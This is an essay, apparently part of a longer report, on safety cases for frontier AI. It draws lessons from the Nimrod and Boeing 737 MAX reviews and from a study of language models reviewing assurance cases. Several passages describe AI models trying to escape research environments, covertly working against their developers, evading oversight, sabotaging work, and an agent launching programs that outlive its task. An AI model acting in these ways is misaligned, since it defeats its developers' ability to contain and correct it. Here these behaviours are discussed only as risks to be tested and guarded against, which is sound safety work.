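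At each stage, OpenAI evaluates whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's abilities and access. This is the right claim to examine, and some of the company's tests address it. For example, teams of its strongest models continually try to escape the research environment, which tests several barriers together against the kind of model they have to contain. But a failed attempt is evidence only that those models are unable to escape, and a later model may succeed.

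Outside organisations will examine some of these connections too. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has agreed to give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access to its internal models and systems. Most of their assignments concern one layer. For example, Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. But Apollo Research will study whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether the existing safeguards would detect it if they did. Testing only the models or only the safeguards can't answer the second question.

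### What other developers have published

Feakins and colleagues note that both Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their safety frameworks. These frameworks commit the companies to making a safety argument but don't contain the argument for a particular model. The closest published counterparts to such an argument are from 2025. Researchers at Google DeepMind released 16 tests of whether a model can evade oversight and understands its own situation, and showed how low scores could support a case that the model is unable to scheme against its developers. Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage work on their own initiative, which it judged very low but not negligible.

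Both explain why their test scores should matter, rather than only listing them. But they concern models that are well over a year old, and an inability argument in particular has to be made again for each more capable model. They therefore show what a developer's case can look like but provide little evidence about the models of late 2026.

### The criticism from safety engineering

Feakins and colleagues argue that safety cases for frontier AI use the name of an established practice but leave out most of its methods. Two influential papers justify safety cases for AI partly by pointing out that nuclear power, aviation and other industries use them. The experience of those industries doesn't support AI developers' safety cases if the developers leave out the techniques those industries rely on.

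Feakins and colleagues' main complaint, illustrated by their comparison with aircraft, is that developers argue mostly from tests of the finished model. In established practice, engineers begin the safety case at the start of development and maintain it until they retire the system, but one influential framework for AI focuses on a "deployment window". They also criticise the suggestion that arguments about a company's culture matter only for less capable systems. They think a safe organisation matters more as a system becomes more powerful and harder to understand.

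OpenAI's September guidelines partly meet this criticism, since they begin before deployment and make named leaders responsible. Government testers are also paying attention to risks before deployment. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge during development, and that progress has outpaced several practices for managing them. But a safety case that covers only reinforcement learning is still the kind of single-stage case that Feakins and colleagues object to.

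In 2025, Ibrahim Habli and colleagues proposed an alternative called the BIG argument, short for balanced, integrated and grounded. A safety case should weigh safety alongside other ethical concerns such as privacy and fairness, connect the technical argument to the social one, and build on established safety practice, including close attention to the context of use. The case for the model is then one part of a case for the whole system. At the hospital, the author would start with the ways a patient could be harmed, such as a delayed appointment after a stroke, and work back to what the language model, the nurse and the booking office each have to do. The model's general test scores would count only so far as they supported one of those requirements.

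### A model with no single deployment

The developers' best reply is that a general-purpose model has no single deployment to test. The same model may sort referral letters in a hospital, write software for a bank and help a child with homework. Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, observe that deployment varies in type and degree, from access through the developer's servers to publishing the model for anyone to run. Their definition of a frontier developer also excludes companies that build products on that developer's models. Lee and colleagues agree that traditional safety cases depend on clear system boundaries and stable designs, which generative AI lacks. If the developer had to wait for a complete case for every use, it could never release the model.

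This reply is strong for outside customers but weak for training and internal use. OpenAI owns the computers on which it trains a model, writes the rules for its employees, and chooses the monitors. Before a training run begins, it knows far more about the surrounding system than the hospital's supplier knows about the hospital. A developer can reasonably make a whole-system case for these uses, and test the containment, the monitors and the people on call together.

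For outside use, the developer and its customers could divide the work with an assume-guarantee contract. The supplier of the hospital's model might guarantee a certain accuracy on English referral letters if the text is clean and a nurse reviews the doubtful cases. The hospital would have to show that it meets those conditions. The developer would still need to test a varied sample of real deployments, since customers may misunderstand or ignore the conditions.

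Such contracts don't work for deliberate misuse, because an attacker has no reason to keep to the conditions. For misuse, the developer has to make a claim about every deployment it allows. That claim is easier to support if the developer allows fewer deployments, for example by restricting the system's most dangerous abilities to customers whose identity and purpose it has checked.

### Whether the science exists

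Even a well-defined deployment might not be enough. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, accepts the safety engineers' description of good practice but doubts that anyone knows how to apply it to advanced AI. He argues that engineers who try will immediately meet the unsolved scientific problems of agent foundations, a field that tries to explain in general terms what an agent is and how it forms goals and reasons about the world and itself.

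Long begins with the system boundary. Engineers put everything they are responsible for inside it and treat the rest as the environment. If the boundary is too narrow, they overlook risks they should have addressed, and if it is too wide, they have to answer for things they can't control. They also usually limit the safety claim to specified conditions and to intended use rather than hostile use.

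An AI agent makes each of these decisions difficult. If it writes a program that keeps running after its task ends, the program may belong inside the system boundary, even though nobody knew about it when they drew it. Unlike a bridge, the agent can also leave the specified conditions through its own actions, for example by looking for a tool its developers didn't expect it to use. The usual distinction between intended and hostile use assumes that hostility comes from outside the system. To decide whether a model might itself work against its users, engineers would need a reliable way to determine its goals.

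Long is a doctoral student in the University of York's safety assurance community, where Habli and Feakins also work, so the three critiques share a background, but they reach different conclusions. Feakins and colleagues believe that the established methods can handle most of the problems if AI developers learn to use them, while Long doubts that the methods are ready for the most capable systems. His objection is strongest against the claim that a model behaves as intended, which depends on what the model's goals are. It is weaker against a safeguards argument, because engineers can test whether a barrier holds without a theory of the model it contains. But they still have to judge how capable that model could be, which raises some of the same scientific problem.

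Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. He thinks companies under pressure to continue would therefore get weak arguments approved. For now, he prefers simpler limits, such as a six-month delay before a company may use a new model for AI research, while researchers develop a better science of risk assessment.

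David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's frontier launches before he resigned in October 2026, wants AI companies to operate more like nuclear plants, with layers of redundancy and staff from industries that already manage serious risks. According to Asianet Newsable, he also warned that current tests can't guarantee safe behaviour after deployment, and called for new science to ensure models behave safely when people aren't watching. Companies can adopt independent reviews, automatic pauses and separate layers of protection now, but these don't show that a model will behave in use as it did in its tests.

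## Why reviews have approved weak assurance cases

Westover worries that companies under pressure would get weak arguments approved. Similar failures have happened in older industries, and two of the best documented involve the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft, and the American certification of the Boeing 737 MAX. In both, experienced organisations checked and accepted the safety work, and a closer check could probably have prevented the accidents that followed.

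### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air. The crew had no chance of controlling the fire, and the aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The British government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, an aviation barrister, to investigate the accident and the aircraft's safety case. He published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009.

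The hazard was easy to understand. A duct carried hot air between the engines so that the crew could shut one down in flight and restart it. According to SPE, an engineers' society, the duct ran close to fuel pipes and through the bottom of a bay that held leaked fuel. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) puts the temperature of the hot pipes at 400 degrees. The crew could not reach that part of the fuselage, which had no automatic fire suppression. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* dates the design flaws behind the accident to 1969, 1979 and 1989, so an engineer who checked only the latest modification could have missed the danger.

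BAE Systems, the manufacturer, drew up the safety case with a Ministry of Defence project team, and the defence technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The work ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to passages quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open", meaning unresolved, and 30% "unclassified", according to the Haddon-Cave Review's executive summary, which is reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The fire hazard from the hot duct, listed as H73, was one of those still open.

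A reviewer could have stopped the safety case at the handover meetings in 2004. According to the summary, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the task, and QinetiQ supported the sign-off without having read the company's reports. Haddon-Cave recalls that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. QinetiQ's representatives only needed to ask how many hazards were still open and which of those could destroy the aircraft, because an honest answer would have included H73.

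Even a careful reading of the list might not have been enough, because somebody also had to judge each hazard correctly. Army Technology reported that Baber, who led the ministry's project team, said the team had graded an explosion in that bay as "improbable". He thought the hazard should have had a higher grade, which would have required further action.

Haddon-Cave blames a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record is weaker evidence than it seems. By the rule of three, 30 years without such a fire show only, with 95% confidence, that the fleet would average fewer than one every ten years. The last design flaw dated from 1989, so by 2004 the fleet had flown with all of them for only about 15 years, which supports a claim of fewer than one fire every five years. The RAF was also using the ageing aircraft more heavily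 than before, over Kosovo, Iraq and Afghanistan.

The people who knew the aircraft best could have corrected this picture, but nobody at its home base, RAF Kinloss, had helped write the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed. Money was also short, and in the Review's chapter on organisational causes, reproduced by the RAF association UKMAMS OBA, Haddon-Cave finds that managers had not sufficiently heeded warnings about the conflict between shrinking resources and growing demands. He counts the safety case as one of seven factors in the loss and as the best opportunity to prevent it.

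### The certification of the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had a set of safety analyses rather than a single safety case of the British kind. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) checks new aircraft against regulations, and manufacturers submit these analyses to show that their aircraft comply. Together, the analyses form an argument that the aircraft is safe, and this argument can fail in the same ways as a safety case.

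Two Boeing 737 Max aircraft crashed soon after take-off, one near Jakarta in October 2018 and one near Addis Ababa in March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people, according to Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019). On both flights, a software function called MCAS, which adjusts the tail to push the nose down, had put the aircraft badly out of trim. MCAS responds to the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air. The FAA's review of the aircraft (2021) lists as the first two safety issues that MCAS used a single angle-of-attack sensor and that it could reset itself and repeat its command.

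The FAA also asked experts from NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to examine the certification with some of its own staff. Their report, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), describes how MCAS changed during development. Boeing had used an earlier version of MCAS on a military tanker and at first designed the 737 MAX version for tight turns at high speed. Revision C of the software requirements contained only high-speed values. During flight tests, Boeing added low-speed values in Revision D so that MCAS would also stop the nose from rising too readily in slow flight. The FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E, but the reviewers found no documented safety analysis of the MCAS software after Revision C.

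Boeing left the analysis as it was partly because it considered high speed the critical case. It also reasoned that several false activations were no worse than one, because the pilots would bring the aircraft back into trim after each. That is true if they undo every command completely, but if they undo only 80% of each, five commands leave the aircraft as badly out of trim as one uncorrected command.

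Another shortcut was in Boeing's analysis of the sensors. Boeing had already classed the loss of one angle-of-attack sensor combined with a false reading from the other as catastrophic, so it did not update the analysis when it added MCAS, and it did not separately evaluate a false reading from one sensor. But a less severe failure can carry more risk if it is more common. Suppose each sensor fails on one flight in 100,000, independently of the other. Both then fail on one flight in ten billion. If MCAS depends on one sensor, and 1% of that sensor's failures lead to a crash, these crashes occur on one flight in ten million, a thousand times as often as both sensors fail together.

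The Joint Authorities Technical Review's central finding about the argument is that the documents Boeing submitted contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete and integrated function. Boeing had spread the description and safety analyses over several documents, many of them revisions of documents for the previous 737, and had reused parts of the old assessment without sufficiently checking that they still applied. Its analysis of a false MCAS activation did not adequately consider that a false angle-of-attack reading could set off several other effects in the cockpit, which might distract the pilots from noticing that the tail was moving. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond as they had on earlier models, but nobody had formally tested that assumption with MCAS installed.

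American rules allowed much of this piecemeal work. When a manufacturer changes an approved design, it has to reassess the changed parts and the areas they affect, but not the rest of the aircraft. This rule relies on a decomposition argument. The reviewers concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule, and that it worked for separate changes but did not adequately cover cumulative effects or how systems work together.

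The FAA had also delegated much of the checking to Boeing. The Boeing organisation that made certification decisions on the FAA's behalf had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that oversaw it had 45, including 24 engineers. The FAA at first let Boeing accept about 40% of the certification plans but kept the safety documents related to MCAS. It later delegated those documents too. The reviewers saw signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who did this work. These employees had to try to resolve difficult questions inside Boeing before involving the FAA's experts.

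The Joint Authorities Technical Review does not object to delegation itself, which most aviation authorities use, but its members believe the FAA's involvement would probably have led to a safer MCAS. Although they can't prove this, they point to features a specialist might have questioned, such as the lack of any comparison between sensors. The best time to question these features was when Boeing added the low-speed values, because that change made the existing assessment out of date.

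### Faults in the argument and faults in the review

| | Nimrod | 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|
| Missing interaction | Leaking fuel and a hot duct in one bay | A false sensor reading, MCAS and other cockpit effects at the same time |
| Stale assumption | Thirty years of flying show that the aircraft is safe | An analysis for high speed also covers low speed, and pilots will respond as before |
| Who checked | QinetiQ, which had not read the reports | Mostly Boeing employees acting for the FAA |
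| Problem with the paperwork | Nobody acted on the list of open hazards | No single document described the whole function |
| Best chance to stop it | The handover meetings in 2004 | The addition of low-speed values during flight tests |

The missing interactions and stale assumptions are faults in the argument, and would have been there even with better reviewers. The faults in the review explain why nobody corrected them. A project can have one kind of fault without the other. If QinetiQ had read the reports and insisted on an answer about H73, the Nimrod safety case, despite its poor start, might have saved the aircraft.

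The two reviews failed differently, though. The Nimrod reports plainly showed that the work was unfinished, so a reviewer mainly had to read them and object. On the 737 MAX, FAA staff would not have learned key details of MCAS from the submitted documents, such as its sensor inputs and how far it could move the tail. Even a diligent reader could have approved those documents. To catch the omissions, the reviewer would have needed to know that the design had changed, or to ask the engineers to describe the complete function.

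The volume of paper made both tasks harder. Haddon-Cave complains that military safety cases gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and that consultants made the documents long partly to justify their invoices. He also quotes a witness at the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash who said that auditors tended to follow paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Such an auditor could have correctly confirmed that the Nimrod project held its meetings and produced its reports.

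### Leveson's criticism and the replies

Leveson argues that safety cases encourage this failure. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016), she objects to basing certification on an argument that a system is safe. People who have to make that argument tend to look for evidence that supports it and overlook the rest, which is confirmation bias. In a 2014 mailing-list discussion, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, the safety researcher Andrew Rae summarised another of her concerns, that a regulator who reads such an argument may adopt its authors' outlook instead of opposing them. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that her criticisms echo those of Haddon-Cave, who wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" because their purpose is to manage risk, not to assume safety.

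An approval is weak evidence that a system is safe if reviewers also approve most unsafe systems. Suppose that 70% of the systems a regulator sees are safe enough, and that its reviewers approve 95% of those. If they also approve 80% of the unsafe systems, an approved system has a 73% chance of being safe, barely more than before the review. If they approve only 20% of the unsafe systems, the chance is 92%. Both kinds of reviewer approve safe systems at the same rate, so a regulator can't tell which kind it has from the approved systems that turned out well.

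In the same 2014 discussion, the safety researcher Peter Ladkin asked why the delegated reviewers in civil aerospace do not suffer from confirmation bias "in spades" if it is so serious. A related message, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, says that some companies present the same case for the same equipment to both aviation certifiers and safety-case assessors, and that its author saw no systematic difference in how the two groups judge it.

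The 737 MAX complicates Ladkin's question, because delegated aerospace reviewers approved a badly flawed analysis under a system he had used as a favourable comparison. But the accident also supports his underlying point, because it happened without a British-style safety case. A manufacturer can also look for confirmation when it fills in compliance documents. The Joint Authorities Technical Review saw signs of this, such as hazard reports that seemed to record a finished design instead of helping to shape it. But it did not attribute this to confirmation bias, and other causes such as schedules and staffing could have had the same effect.

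Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, of the University of York, accept part of Leveson's criticism. In *Safety Cases*, they reject the objections that assume authors write a safety case only at the end of development, but they consider the risk of confirmation bias credible. Hobbs (2015) goes further in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, writing that researchers have shown it to be extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias. If so, a regulator can't rely on careful authors and must have someone else look for flaws in the case.

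Haddon-Cave wants to keep safety cases, which he calls invaluable when people use them properly. He recommends that the organisation operating the equipment write short ones itself, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain it. He and Leveson both want people to search for danger. They disagree mainly about whether a document that has to end in a claim of safety can support that search.

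### Whether assurance cases make systems safer

Habli and colleagues call the evidence for the value of safety cases poor. In the main study they discuss, Rinehart and colleagues extract seven claims about assurance cases, for example that the cases organise information better than conventional methods and offer an efficient route to certification. The study is based on interviews and earlier literature, little of which is systematic. Habli and colleagues also say that published accounts of large projects that used safety cases successfully are little more than detailed anecdotes. The fall in British offshore accidents after Piper Alpha can't settle whether safety cases are valuable either.

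An experiment to test directly whether safety cases prevent accidents would have to be very large. Suppose that 1% of systems without a safety case have a catastrophic accident during their lives, and that a safety case halves that risk. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need to follow about 4,700 systems in each group. They would also have to persuade developers to accept random assignment of who writes a safety case. Habli and colleagues point out that managers are unlikely to pay for even one duplicate system.

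The same difficulty affects nearly every safety activity, so the lack of proof is not a reason to drop safety cases in particular. It is more useful to compare safety cases with other ways to spend the money. Writing a safety case takes engineers away from other work, and some researchers think detailed standards for each industry would be a better investment. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* describes the worst outcome as a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe and spend little time making it safe.

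Habli and colleagues propose studying how safety cases might help, not only whether they do. Engineers may understand their system better because they have to explain it. If so, software that wrote the safety case for them could remove that benefit while producing a better document. Researchers would observe real projects, compare rival explanations (including some in which safety cases do harm), and record the setting, because a method that suits a railway may not suit a hospital.

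In a cheaper experiment, researchers could plant flaws in several safety cases, such as an unresolved hazard left out of the conclusion. They could then give the cases to groups of reviewers with different instructions and count how many flaws each group finds. This would estimate how often reviewers approve bad cases, which the calculation above shows is the number a regulator most needs. It would not show whether accidents fall, and planted flaws may be easier to notice than real ones.

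### Reviewers who look for defeaters

The Nimrod case shows that calling a reviewer independent achieves little. QinetiQ was not part of BAE Systems or the ministry, but it did not read the reports. An independent reviewer has to examine the evidence, search for defeaters and be able to stop the approval. OpenAI's guidelines give some leaders that power through veto rights. The Joint Authorities Technical Review similarly recommends that manufacturers have a safety group that is separate from the designers and has the authority to influence the design.

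One reviewer is probably too few. In Greenwell and colleagues' study of fallacies, two readers marked 15 and 18 problems in the same safety case, and only about four were the same. Biologists use such overlaps to estimate the size of an animal population, and the same method can give a rough total for the safety case. The second reader found four of the first reader's 15 problems, or about 27%. If that reader found the same share of all the problems, there were about 68, and the two readers together missed more than half. One reader stopped marking a recurring mistake, which probably inflates this estimate, but the true total could be higher if some problems are hard for everyone to see.

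People who are independent of a project can also know less about the system. Haddon-Cave wants the case written in-house because consultants may never have seen the aircraft. Some of the FAA engineers who oversaw Boeing had limited experience of key technical aspects of the 737 MAX. A sensible division is for people who operate and maintain the system to help write the case, and for outsiders with direct access to the engineers to challenge it. Tim Kelly, who developed modular safety cases, warns that organisations too often have people who can write a case but not criticise one.

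### Requiring end-to-end evidence

A regulator could also refuse a case that contains only component evidence. For the 737 MAX, one useful test would have put ordinary airline pilots in a full cockpit simulator with a false angle-of-attack reading, MCAS active and every resulting warning on. Boeing had not fully assessed the crew's workload in that situation. Like the run from launch to engine firing that Boeing omitted for Starliner, the test would have examined together the parts of an interaction that had been analyzed separately.

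The simulator would have had to be realistic enough. The reviewers noticed that in Boeing's engineering simulator, the wheel for moving the tail by hand did not reproduce the forces pilots would feel in the aircraft. A crew might therefore have recovered easily in the simulator by turning a wheel they could barely move in flight.

A rule of this kind might have done harm in the Nimrod's case. The ministry already had the most direct end-to-end evidence, thousands of complete flights by the real aircraft, and people used it to justify the belief that the aircraft was safe anyway. A few more test flights would almost certainly have ended without a fire. Finding the fault required an engineer to look into the bay, see fuel pipes next to a hot duct, and ask what would happen if a pipe leaked. A regulator should therefore ask for end-to-end tests of interactions that testers can provoke, and for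 analysis and inspection where the dangerous combination is too rare to wait for.

An approval should lapse when the requirements it was based on change. If the approval of the 737 MAX safety assessment had applied only to Revision C of the requirements, Revision D would have cancelled it automatically, and Boeing would have had to explain why the old analysis still held. The reviewers also recommend that the FAA reject descriptions of a function that are scattered over several documents, question a manufacturer's assumptions, and require support for all of them.

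### Language models as reviewers

Human review is slow and expensive, so Yu and colleagues tested in November 2025 whether language models could do some of it. They gave four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) the text of four assurance cases, for a pump that delivers pain relief, a messaging server, a lane-keeping system and part of a self-driving car. The models judged each case on whether the argument is understandable, whether its structure is correct, whether it is complete and unambiguous, and whether it withstands criticism. They used three kinds of instruction and ran each combination five times, which produced 960 reviews.

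The models' average ratings were mostly close to 3 on a scale from 1 (perfect) to 5 (totally flawed), but their individual ratings hardly matched. Yu and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when all raters agree and 0 when they agree no more than by chance, and found values from −0.16 to 0.15. Those figures are imprecise because there were only four cases, but a regulator could not treat any one model's rating as a measurement of a case's quality.

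The written comments were more helpful. One of the researchers scored every review for how informative, coherent and useful it was, again with 1 as the best score. Step-by-step instructions improved the results considerably. DeepSeek-R1 did best, averaging 1.95 with both the instructions and a worked example, and GPT-4o did worst, averaging 3.59 with neither. For instance, DeepSeek-R1 detected that nothing in the pump's safety case supported the claim that the pump's designers had dealt with the risk of overdoses.

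The models struggled most to judge whether a case was complete and unambiguous, because they had not seen the outside documents that the cases referred to and wrongly reported them as problems. They also had trouble with defeaters. When Yu and colleagues asked for these with step-by-step instructions, the reviews scored 1.1 to 1.7 for informativeness, where lower is better, but 2.7 to 3.55 for usefulness. A review can thus be clear without being much use to an engineer. In one review, DeepSeek-R1 objected that a set of test logs might not cover both the design and the operation of the self-driving component. This is a good question, but the model had not seen the logs, so a person would have to answer it.

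All four models sometimes flagged problems that did not exist. In the pump's safety case, two claims mistakenly had the same label, and Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged both as lacking evidence when only one did. All four also sometimes missed claims marked as undeveloped. For the Nimrod, this would have been the most serious error, because the fatal hazard was on a list of unfinished work.

The study has no agreed list of the flaws in each case, so it can't show what share of them the models found, and one of its authors scored the reviews. The models are now old, and newer ones may well do better. Yu and colleagues conclude that people still have to check and refine the models' reviews, and warn that human reviewers may trust them too much. Using several models might not solve this, since models often make the same mistakes, and a model that helped to write a case may be bad at finding its flaws.

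Ordinary software may be the better tool for finding simple gaps. A spreadsheet filter could have counted the Nimrod's open hazards in seconds, and a version check could have shown that the MCAS analysis was older than the software. A regulator could require both checks before submission, which would free its reviewers, with or without a language model, to look for interactions that nobody has written down.
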